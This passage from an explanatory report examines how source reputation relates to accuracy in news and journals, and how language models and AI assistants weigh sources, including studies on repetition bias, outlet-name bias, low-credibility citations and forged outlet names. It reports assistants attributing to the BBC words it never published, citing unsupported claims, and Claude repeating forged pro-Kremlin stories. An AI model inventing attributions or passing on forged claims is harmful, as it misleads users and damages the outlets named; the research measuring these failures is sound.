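That left 706 articles, of which the coders rated 516 mostly true, 169 a mix of true and false, and 21 mostly false. The researchers counted the last two groups as fake news. For the 662 articles from left- or right-leaning outlets, these verdicts matched the source labels only 51% of the time. In Rutgers University's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*, Lauren Feldman, one of the researchers, compares labelling articles by their source to flipping a coin.

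The labels carried a little information. Of the articles from "fake" sources, 32% were misleading, compared with 24% of those from "real" sources, so the odds of an article being misleading were about 1.5 times as high if it came from a "fake" source. An assistant would therefore be wrong to ignore the labels entirely, but much more wrong to believe every article from "real" sources and reject every article from "fake" ones.

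The results for individual outlets show why the labels did so badly.

| Outlet | Source label | Misleading articles |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | Real | 0 of 39 |
| Salon | Real | 4 of 76 |
| National Review | Real | 9 of 37 |
| News Busters | Real | 32 of 79 |
| Shareblue | Fake | 7 of 62 |
| Breitbart | Fake | 18 of 80 |
| Infowars | Fake | 13 of 43 |
| Palmer Report | Fake | 47 of 63 |

Reputation distinguishes CNN from Palmer Report, a left-wing blog, very well, but it ranks News Busters, a conservative site that criticises the media, and Shareblue, a liberal site, in the wrong order. Most articles were accurate even at Infowars. One likely reason, according to Lin and colleagues, is that low-quality sites often reprint stories from agencies such as the Associated Press.

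The study probably makes source labels look worse than they are. One exaggerated claim or misleading headline was enough to count as fake news, so a site that invents events would count the same as one that exaggerates them. The study also dropped politically neutral articles, which removed much of the plain reporting that established outlets do best. It left CNN and National Public Radio out of the comparison because it classed both as centrist. All 44 articles from those two outlets were accurate, and including them would have raised the agreement to 54%. None of the 18 outlets was a news agency.

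The coders also introduced a bias in the other direction by checking some claims against what several reputable newspapers had reported. An error that those newspapers shared could have passed as true.

Developers often train misinformation detectors on articles that carry their source's label, because labelling each article individually is expensive. One dataset labelled this way, TI-CNN, holds 20,015 articles, according to *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024). In earlier work, members of the Rutgers team had trained a detector on source labels and reported 88% accuracy. When they trained the same kind of detector on individual article labels, using the same text features, its accuracy was 74.5%.

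The detector was weaker than even that figure suggests. Park and colleagues compare the figure with 58.9%, which they give as the score for putting every article in the larger class. But by their own counts, 472 of the 662 articles were true, so calling every article true would have scored 71%. The detector had learned very little about which articles were misleading. Park and colleagues suggest that the earlier detector did well because it could recognise each outlet's writing style, and every article from an outlet had the same label. A developer who tests a detector on source labels may therefore be measuring how well it identifies publishers.

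Ordinary newspapers also make many small errors that don't show up in any rating. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked sources for local stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they reported errors in 61% of them. Some of these were matters of opinion, such as complaints about emphasis, and people in the news may be sensitive about how reporters portray them. In a later study of ten newspapers, Maier found that the papers corrected fewer than 2% of the flawed articles. A newspaper can therefore pass NewsGuard's test of regular corrections while leaving nearly all of its errors uncorrected, so an assistant should not assume that an old story without a correction has been checked and found accurate.

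### Accurate stories that mislead

An article can also pass every fact check and leave readers with a false belief. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied this with Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Misleading stories that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged misinformation, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024). A story's total effect depends on both its persuasiveness and its reach. The researchers used a model to estimate that the unflagged stories did about 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the flagged ones, and most of the unflagged stories came from credible mainstream outlets, according to ScienceAlert.

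Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after receiving it. The *Chicago Tribune* published the best-known story of the second kind, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. The newspaper scores 0.87 on Lin and colleagues' list.

Such a story is weak evidence that a vaccine is dangerous. Among a million adults with an average 1% chance of dying in a given year, about 380 will die in any two weeks, vaccinated or not. A newspaper could therefore find a death to report whether the vaccine was safe or dangerous, so the likelihood ratio of the report is close to 1. The newspaper's reputation makes it more certain that the doctor died, but it doesn't support readers' inference that the vaccine was dangerous.

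Much of the difference comes from the size of the outlets' audiences, so the study doesn't show that mainstream outlets are less accurate than fringe ones. The figure of 46 is an estimate from a model that predicts how posts change people's intentions, not a count of people who refused the vaccine. Still, the study reveals a gap in domain ratings, because an assistant that used them to choose its sources would exclude the microchip story and keep the one about the doctor. To answer a question about vaccine safety well, the assistant would also have to look for death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

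### Prestigious journals

Scientists usually rank journals by impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. These rankings match scientists' own opinions of the journals well. In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (2018), the neurobiologist Björn Brembs reviewed studies that compare journals of different rank and concluded that experiments in prestigious journals are no more sound than those elsewhere, and often less so.

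Prestigious journals retract more of their papers, but retractions affect only about 0.05% of papers, and famous journals have more readers to spot mistakes. Brembs therefore bases his case on features of unretracted papers that do not depend on how many people read them.

He considers the evidence from crystallography the strongest. Crystallographers work out the three-dimensional structure of molecules, and a structure can be scored by how far the distances between its atoms depart from known values. Structures in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and two other leading journals scored significantly worse than average. The scores allow for the complexity of the molecule, so the difference does not arise because these journals publish harder structures.

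Researchers compared each of 81 studies of genes and psychiatric traits with the combined result of all studies of the same question. Those in higher-ranking journals overestimated the effects more and used smaller samples. Among 2,671 papers on animal experiments, those in higher-ranking journals were less likely to report assigning animals to groups at random.

Brembs also reviews studies of statistical power, the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect. Among 650 neuroscience studies, power was unrelated to journal rank. In cognitive neuroscience and psychology, it was lower in higher-ranking journals.

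Bayes' rule shows how much a study's statistical power affects the strength of its evidence. Suppose that scientists report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If their experiment has 80% power, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 5, or 16. At 20% power, the ratio is only 4. If the odds that the effect is real were 1 to 4 beforehand, a positive result raises its probability from 20% to 80% in the high-powered experiment, but only to 50% in the low-powered one. An assistant can often estimate power from the sample size in the paper, and it would learn more from that than from the journal's name.

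Relying on prestige may even lead an assistant to trust the wrong paper. *Deep impact*, an earlier review that Brembs wrote with two colleagues, describes a common pattern in which a high-ranking journal publishes a striking finding, then lower-ranking journals publish replications that find a weaker effect or none. An assistant that found both the original paper and the replications, and trusted the more prestigious journal, would believe the original and dismiss the evidence against it.

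Some of the evidence Brembs reviews favors higher-ranking journals. They publish fewer papers with duplicated images, which can be a sign of fraud. Of four studies on whether medical papers met standards for good evidence, two found that papers in higher-ranking journals did better, and two found no difference. Brembs (2018) later corrected several errors in the review, including a sentence that confused rejection rates with acceptance rates, but none of the conclusions changed.

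Brembs's review has weaknesses that matter more than those slips. He argues that the hierarchy of journals is a threat to science, and he does not describe a systematic search for studies, so he may have missed or undervalued some that favour prestigious journals. Several of his measures are also indirect. A paper may not mention random assignment only because it had less space for its methods. One study found more spreadsheet errors in the data files of higher-ranking journals, perhaps because those journals publish longer lists of genes. Another compared just two psychology journals.

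Leading journals also look for surprising results, which are more likely to be wrong even when the methods are equally good. A result with a likelihood ratio of 16 makes a claim 80% probable if its prior odds were 1 to 4, but only about 44% probable if they were 1 to 20. The editors may not be at fault, since they may be choosing careful work on risky questions, but an assistant would still have reason to doubt the surprising claim.

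Replications test the findings more directly. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of them, or 62%. The replication effects averaged about half the size of the originals. The project included no lower-ranking journals, so it doesn't show whether their findings would have replicated less often. Brembs notes that the biomedical replication efforts that covered several journals were too small to settle the question, though the top journals did not stand out in them.

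*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* gives one reason why findings shrink. It examined 18 articles that each reported several experiments, and estimated the probability that all the experiments in each article would succeed. If each of five experiments has a 60% chance of success, for example, all five will succeed only about 8% of the time. For 15 of the 18 articles, the probability was below 10%. The scientists may have left out failed experiments or analysed the data until they got the result they wanted. This analysis too covers a single journal, so although it shows that prestige did not prevent the problem, it cannot show whether prestige caused it.

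### From fabricators to established names

Reputation distinguishes ordinary news outlets from sites that routinely invent stories much better than it distinguishes ordinary outlets from one another. The table gives ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from three of the sets that Lin and colleagues compared.

| Website | Fact-checkers | Ad Fontes Media | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
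| *Washington Post* | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| *USA Today* | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

All three raters put Before It's News, a site known for conspiracy theories, at the bottom. But the fact-checkers rate the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* above the other two newspapers, while Ad Fontes Media rates them below. Four newspapers are only an illustration, but raters can disagree like this even when their ratings correlate highly across thousands of websites, because those correlations depend a lot on the gap between the best sites and the worst.

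The scores also cluster near the top. NewsGuard's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* found that 70% of the outlets it analysed in the state were highly credible, with an average score of 93.4 out of 100. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 6,000 sources as highly credible, more than half of those it rates. If two highly rated outlets disagree about the number of recalled heaters, an assistant can seldom use their ratings to choose between them.

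An assistant can therefore use domain ratings to set aside a content farm, or at least to demand more evidence from it. But a score of 1.00 for Reuters and 0.95 for Agence France-Presse gives it little reason to believe Reuters over Agence France-Presse. It should also allow for ratings that are out of date. Lühring and colleagues found that NewsGuard reviews a site about every 249 days on average and that the site's score changes only about every 570 days, so a site that changed hands last month may still have its previous owner's rating.

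A single score for a source also hides differences between subjects. The clearest evidence comes from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), for which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. In *Psychological Science*, which covers several branches of the field, 8 of 15 studies in cognitive psychology (topics such as memory and attention) replicated, compared with 7 of 24 in social psychology. These numbers are small, but the other two journals showed the same gap, with 13 of 27 studies replicating in the cognitive psychology journal and 7 of 31 in the social psychology journal. The branch of psychology was therefore a better guide than the journal to whether a finding would replicate.

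## How do language models and AI assistants weigh sources now?

A model that used reputation well would distinguish content farms from ordinary newspapers, then look for other evidence when two ordinary newspapers disagreed. Researchers test what models do by showing them the same information under different source names and measuring how much their answers change.

### Invented sources

Schuster and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building, company or other entity, which differed in only one fact. In one pair, the tables gave different dates of birth for a small business owner called Sarah Kim, and the model had to pick a date by answering A or B. It could not have learned the answer in training, because Sarah Kim does not exist, and nothing in the tables made either date more plausible. The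 researchers built 7,440 such pairs from 373 entities.

They then attributed each table to an invented source, which could be a government agency such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a local newspaper, a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505, or a private individual with a common American name. Because the sources were invented, a model could judge them only by their type, and not by the politics or history of a real outlet.

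A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the researchers could measure a source preference as a difference:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Suppose a model gives one birth date a 50% chance when neither table names a source. If the chance rises to 62% when that date is attributed to the civil registry and the other to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Many models also favour either the first or the second table because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

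All 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They were four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, three of Meta's Llama 3, three of Google's Gemma 3, and three of OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

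This ranking makes sense for a birth date, since registries record births. It would make less sense for a claim that a safety agency ignored reports of heaters catching fire, because an employee posting under a pseudonym might know more than the agency admits.

Every model also tended to favour sources with larger audiences. Schuster and colleagues gave some newspapers a circulation of 100 to 5,000 and others 25,000 to 600,000, and gave social media users either fewer than 100 followers or at least 1,000. To test whether larger numbers alone explained the preference, they relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. So the models were responding to audience size, which Bhadani and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to a website's NewsGuard score. Personal details such as age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

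In another version, the models could respond that the question had no answer. This was correct when the tables named no sources, because the models then had no basis for choosing an answer. Eight of the thirteen models still gave this response a probability below 10% on average. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. An assistant that behaved this way in the recall case would state one of the two figures when it should report that the sources disagree.

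### Repetition

A language model's preference for one source over another can be fairly weak compared with the effect of reading the same claim twice. Schuster and colleagues presented a claim from a government agency alongside a conflicting claim from social media, then strengthened the case for the social media claim in three ways.

| What the model reads on the social media side | Average shift from repetition or an added source |
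|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One copy of the table, naming two users | 6.2 points |

When the social media version appeared twice, every model chose it over the government's, whether or not the copies came from different users. When it appeared only once, the models kept to the government's version, even though two people vouched for the social media version.

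Under Goldman's formula for copied reports, the same user's second post has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. But a shift of 30 points would take an undecided model from 50% to 80%, as if the second post had a ratio of 4. A second user who had checked the fact independently should get real weight, but the models gave the second user very little unless the text appeared twice.

In the recall case, the five small websites would fill five places in the model's context window and Reuters one. A model like these could well answer 400,000, even if all five sites had copied a single press release and the model would favour Reuters over any one of them. Most models also favoured a repeated table with no named source over a single table that had one.

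Schuster and colleagues first tried to fix this by telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources supporting each answer and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. The instructions weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned consistently to its original ranking.

Further training worked better. The researchers took Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and kept an unchanged copy of it as a "teacher". They showed the teacher a conflict without repetition and showed the version in training, the "student", the same conflict with one table repeated. They then adjusted the student to reduce this quantity:

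0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second pushes the student to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

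With this training and a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between a government agency and social media. In conflicts between an agency and an unsourced table, it fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, although the preference for the agency also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so some of what the student learned carried over to other kinds of source.

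However, the student had not learned to distinguish copied claims from independently confirmed ones. If two regulators investigate separately and announce the same recall, their notices will make the same claim, and a model trained to disregard repetition might disregard good evidence. Deleting duplicate text before the model reads it has the same problem. Duplicates are also harder to find on the web than in this experiment, because websites often reword what they copy.

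The experiment also made the models answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that could reason first might notice that the same username appeared on both tables.

### Real names on matching articles

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 mostly small models treat real names. The models included two each from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano), Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In the news test, each model acted as an editor choosing between two articles, which the researchers had generated to match in meaning and then labelled with different outlets in turn. If only the text mattered, each outlet would be chosen in about half of its comparisons. Many outlets were chosen far more or far less often, and the larger models generally had stronger preferences.

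Some of these preferences reflected the sources' expertise in the subject. When the researchers labelled research papers with the names of journals and conferences, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons involving electronics and 51% of those involving groceries. But they also ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics. Still, models that consider a source's field of expertise do better than models that always choose the most famous name.

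Models handled credentials less well. Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with facts about them, such as their age or number of followers. GPT-4.1 Mini ranked sources with fewer followers higher when asked about them directly, but gave more weight to sources with more followers when choosing between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, though both convey the same fact.

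Models used a journal's h5-index more consistently than any other credential. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h of the journal's articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. It is another measure of how often scientists cite a journal, and the studies that Brembs reviewed give little reason to think that highly cited journals publish sounder experiments. A model can therefore use the h5-index consistently and still have little evidence about whether a finding is true.

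Models sometimes failed to recognise an organisation from its account name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of contests when it was labelled by name, but in only 53% when it was labelled by its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models recognised other accounts more reliably, particularly when the handle closely resembled the outlet's name. A model that relies on this resemblance may also favour an impostor with a similar handle.

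### Swapping the labels

Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real journalism, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They asked each model to choose the article that best met journalistic standards. The researchers sometimes showed the outlets' names, sometimes hid them, and sometimes swapped them between articles.

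Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and the preference followed the source label. The models often chose an article from a right-leaning outlet when it was labelled as coming from a left-leaning or centrist one. Telling the models to disregard preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article did little to reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

An editor choosing what to publish is in a somewhat different position from an assistant deciding what to believe. It can be reasonable to trust an article more because of who published it, especially if it describes events the reader cannot check. But the models were given the text of these articles and instructed to judge it. A user who asks an assistant to compare two reports on their merits may not get that comparison.

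Instructions worked better in a second task, in which models chose between Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to focus on price, up from 48%, and the fastest seller 69% of the time when told to focus on delivery speed, up from 54%. Most Amazon sellers are unknown, so the models had fewer familiar names to rely on. It may also be easier for a model to use a particular fact when instructed than to ignore one. If so, telling an assistant to prefer the page that links to the regulator's notice might work better than telling it to ignore Reuters's name.

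The choice of name matters for citations as well. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, wrote 1,340 questions about news events from 2024 and gave each model one left-leaning and one right-leaning article to answer from. They measured the balance of the citations with this index:

(left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

If a model cites left-leaning articles 55 times and right-leaning ones 45 times, the index is 10%. The five models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, scored between 5% and 11%, so the preference was consistent but modest. Removing the outlets' names shrank it considerably, and swapping the names almost reversed it.

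GPT-4o could tell whether an outlet leaned left or right with 99.8% accuracy from its name alone, but with only 63.6% accuracy from an article's text. When Dai and colleagues asked the models to make their citations unbiased, the imbalance grew in nearly all cases.

They ran the same comparison on six standard retrieval methods, which select documents but do not write answers. The methods showed little political preference, and swapping the names changed their choices only slightly. In a system that combines such a method with a language model, the preference for certain outlets would enter mainly when the model writes its answer, so a developer who checked only the search results could miss it.

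Simple instructions may fail because nobody knows in advance which wording will help. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* also finds that outlets' names sway models' judgements, but reports that an automated search for better prompts reduced the bias effectively. An author's nationality can also sway a model's evaluation of a text, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, a summary of research by Germani and Spitale. In the same research, most models agreed slightly less with an argument when it was attributed to another AI.

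### What models report about websites

Another approach is to ask a model directly how credible a website is. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only a web address and asked for a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The latest version, from 2025, covers 7,523 sites and nine models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The researchers compared the scores with Lin and colleagues' combined list of expert ratings.

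All nine models rated Reuters above 0.9. Across the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from similar text. If so, their agreement adds little evidence that their ratings are accurate.

Larger models declined to rate sites more often than smaller models did, usually when the site was unpopular, and made fewer mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. Declining to rate a site is the better response, provided the assistant then looks for other evidence and does not treat an unknown source as a bad one.

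Models can lack information about large outlets as well as small sites. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam asked nine models about Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets, and the larger models often declined to answer because they lacked information. A Bangladeshi newspaper may have millions of readers and a lot to lose at home, but almost no reputation that a model can use.

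The ratings also help explain the political preferences that Khan and Dai found. In Yang and Menczer's data, experts rated left-leaning American sites as more credible on average, so a model that favours them may partly be following reputation rather than politics. But when Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' scores from the models' scores, seven of the nine models still rated left-leaning sites more generously than right-leaning ones. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed the bias. An assistant that adapts to its user's politics could therefore change which sites it rates as credible, as well as its tone.

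A model's rating of a source also doesn't reliably show how the model will use it. Schuster and colleagues compared their models' stated and actual preferences in 195 cases. In 38 of them, the model significantly favoured one source when asked which was more credible and the other when it had to settle a conflict between them. Khan and colleagues found a starker mismatch in Ministral 8B. It stated strong preferences when asked to rank online shops, but the shop had almost no effect on its choice between identical products. A developer who checks only a model's stated preferences could easily misjudge how it will behave.

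All these models are older than the ones behind the leading assistants in late 2026, so the exact numbers may no longer hold. But better models may still have the problem. In these studies, larger models tended to have stronger source preferences, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason, rated websites no better than the others.

### What assistants retrieve

A deployed assistant adds a search engine, hidden instructions and filters to a model, so laboratory results may not apply to it. Yang and Menczer note that leaked instructions for popular assistants seem to include considering the credibility of sources, although the companies have not confirmed this. Claude uses Brave's search engine, while Gemini uses Google's index, according to *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from FDD, a Washington research institute. Many news outlets also block AI tools, and FDD says this is because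 AI companies don't pay for access.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four chat assistants through their ordinary websites in the second half of 2025. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. For each claim they wrote six prompts, three in the voice of a user who wanted to check it and three in the voice of a user who believed it. They then looked up credibility ratings for the websites the assistants cited, mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check, and left out unrated sites.

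| Assistant | Credible citations | Low-credibility citations | Citations per conversation | Statements that cited pages support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 6 | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 8 | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14 | 83% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 20 | 85% |

All four assistants rarely cited sites with low credibility ratings. But ChatGPT cited so many pages that about one in seven of its conversations included a disinformation site, compared with about one in 28 for Perplexity. A user's apparent beliefs made a small difference. Low-credibility sites made up 2.7% of GPT-4o's citations when the user seemed to believe a false claim and 1.8% when the user wanted to check it.

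Some AI assistants rely more heavily than others on the low-credibility pages they cite. Qwen Chat seldom cited low-credibility pages, but when it cited at least one, about 60% of the factual statements in its answer rested on such pages.

GPT-5 switched itself into a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 86% of its citations were credible and 0.4% were low-credibility, compared with 70% and 2.2% in the rest. Reasoning may have helped it choose better pages, or it may have switched modes on questions for which good pages were easier to find.

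The test was also easier than many real questions, because professional fact-checkers had already published an answer to every claim. Fact-checking sites supplied about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations and a third of Perplexity's. Someone who asks about a heater recall an hour after the first reports will find no fact-check to consult. Vykopal and colleagues also measured the reputation of the websites, not the accuracy of the pages, and Park and colleagues showed that the two can differ greatly.

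An assistant can choose a reputable source and still write something that the source does not support. The last column of the table shows that between 14% and 26% of the assistants' factual statements lacked support in the pages they cited. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the researchers used a language model to judge support and showed it only five short passages for each statement.

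### Words the outlet never published

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), they report that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

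Users do not often paste in an excerpt and ask who wrote it, so this test may overstate how often attribution fails in ordinary use. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used more typical questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Of all the answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The journalists may have been strict because their employers compete with assistants for audiences, but any reader could confirm many of the faults by opening the link.

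An earlier BBC study, also from 2025, found that 13% of the quotes that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. In one answer about the Middle East, Perplexity presented the BBC as having called Iran's initial response restrained and Israel's actions aggressive, though the BBC article had not used those words.

A misattribution puts an outlet's reputation behind words it never published. A reader who trusts the BBC will trust a sentence wrongly attributed to it as much as real BBC reporting, although no BBC editor approved the sentence and the BBC's fear of embarrassment did nothing to make it accurate. The BBC's name also makes readers less likely to check the sentence.

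The outlet may pay for the mistake as well. Survey research that the BBC published alongside the 2025 study found that people who notice errors in AI summaries of news often blame the news provider as well as the AI developer. This could weaken the incentive that reputational stakes are supposed to provide. In the earlier example, future premiums worth 90 and a 30% chance of exposure were enough to deter a publisher from telling a lie worth 20. Now suppose that in each period there is also a 5% chance that an assistant's error will destroy the publisher's reputation, however honest the publisher is. Its future premiums are then worth:

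0.9 × 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 62

A lie can cost the publisher these premiums only if an assistant's error has not already done so. The expected loss from lying is therefore 0.3 × 0.95 × 62, or about 18, so the lie worth 20 is now profitable. A source has less reason to protect its reputation if it may lose it anyway, though the effect would usually be smaller than in this example because an assistant's mistake would rarely ruin a publisher completely.

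### Do models respond to stakes?

The ranking that Schuster and colleagues found could reflect stakes, since a newspaper has more to lose than an account called @GrantedMortal7505, but it could also reflect newspapers' larger staffs, larger audiences and better access to officials. To isolate the effect of stakes, an experiment would have to change what a source could lose and keep everything else the same. None of these studies set out to do that, though some of their results are relevant.

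Some of the models' preferences don't seem to follow what a source has to lose. The clearest example is the Associated Press's fact-checking service, which has exactly as much to lose when it posts as @apfactcheck as when it uses its full name. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for it almost disappeared when the test showed only the handle. A social media user who posts the same claim twice has little more to lose than one who posts it once, but the second post was enough to overturn the models' preference for a government agency. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations, although a larger audience can raise the gain from a false story as much as the loss.

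Familiarity alone does not explain the results either. The models had never encountered the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, but they favoured it over a social media user. Khan and colleagues also counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared more often than CNN or the BBC but ranked well below them. The models seem to have absorbed some of what people write about different outlets, and about newspapers and governments in general. This is closer to reputation than to fame, and it may indirectly reflect stakes if people tend to think well of sources with much to lose.

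Schuster and colleagues' method could test more directly whether a model uses stakes. A researcher could give the model two conflicting figures for the number of recalled heaters, one attributed to a manufacturer's filing with a regulator and the other to a social media user. In half of the trials, the model would also read that the manufacturer faces a large fine if its filing is false, and in the other half that a false filing carries no penalty. The manufacturer's name, size and access to the facts would stay the same. If the threat of a fine did not strengthen the model's preference for the filing, the model would not be using stakes.

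## How can false signs of reputation mislead a model?

If a model favours respected names, dishonest publishers have a reason to imitate them. Signs of reputation, such as a brand, a web address or an expert's title, are useful only if the people who display them would face consequences for publishing a falsehood.

Suppose a rival wants people to believe that the heater manufacturer has recalled 400,000 heaters instead of 40,000. It could attach the figure to a well-known name, make up a name that sounds respectable, or pay to use a real one. The table lists the main kinds of false sign, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

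| False sign | Main cost to the faker | Who loses if the claim proves false |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted outlet's name or logo | Almost nothing | The outlet, which never made the claim |
| Invented experts, pollsters or citations | Almost nothing | Whoever repeats them |
| A website styled as a local newspaper | A template and a few articles | Often nobody whom readers can identify |
| The same claim on many sites | Little for each extra site | No single site has much to lose |
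| A bought or expired web address | The purchase price | The buyer, who may already have recovered the price |
| An article on a reputable site | A fee | Mostly the host, not the writer |

As with a lavish website, a higher price does not by itself make a sign more trustworthy.

### Borrowed names and invented experts

In early 2026 a video with the logo of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had deserted and were staying there illegally. *Le Point* had not reported this. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) found that Claude repeated the story in two answers, citing a pro-Kremlin site that attributed it to the magazine. Another forgery attributed to Human Rights Watch the claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the Tisza river to avoid conscription. Claude confirmed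 that too, although Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years.

The forgers had no trust premium of their own to lose, so their r in the honesty condition is zero. Without a threat of legal punishment, any gain makes the lie worthwhile for them, however likely readers are to discover it. *Le Point* bears the risk instead, since some viewers may blame it for the story.

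A forger can mislead a model without using an outlet's exact name. The Decoder quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots have confused century-old newspapers with Russian propaganda sites that use similar names. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with account names, models recognised a handle more reliably when it resembled the outlet's name, which suggests why chatbots make this mistake.

Experts are also easy to invent. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes a polling firm called Median, which reported that the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, was leading a rival by nearly 12 points. Bass cited the poll in a post as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post when the poll turned out to be bogus. A 21-year-old recent graduate later revealed that he was behind it. An established pollster would have risked losing clients by inventing a result, but Median had no clients,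 and Bass suffered much of the embarrassment.

A false citation can make a claim look as if it comes from a court or a journal. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge could fine them because opposing lawyers had looked up the cases and the court knew who had signed the brief. If the same citations had appeared on an anonymous web page, probably no one would have checked them or known whom to fine.

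### Newspapers without readers

A political group can exploit the reputation of local newspapers by setting up a website that resembles one, at little cost beyond the website itself. Journalists call such sites "pink slime". A company called Metric Media set up as many as 1,200 of them before the 2020 election, mostly helping conservatives, according to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 on the Democratic side, with names such as the *Milwaukee Metro Times*. These Democratic sites mixed slanted political articles with short items about local sports teams and attractions. In 2024 NewsGuard described 167 similar sites that served Russian interests.

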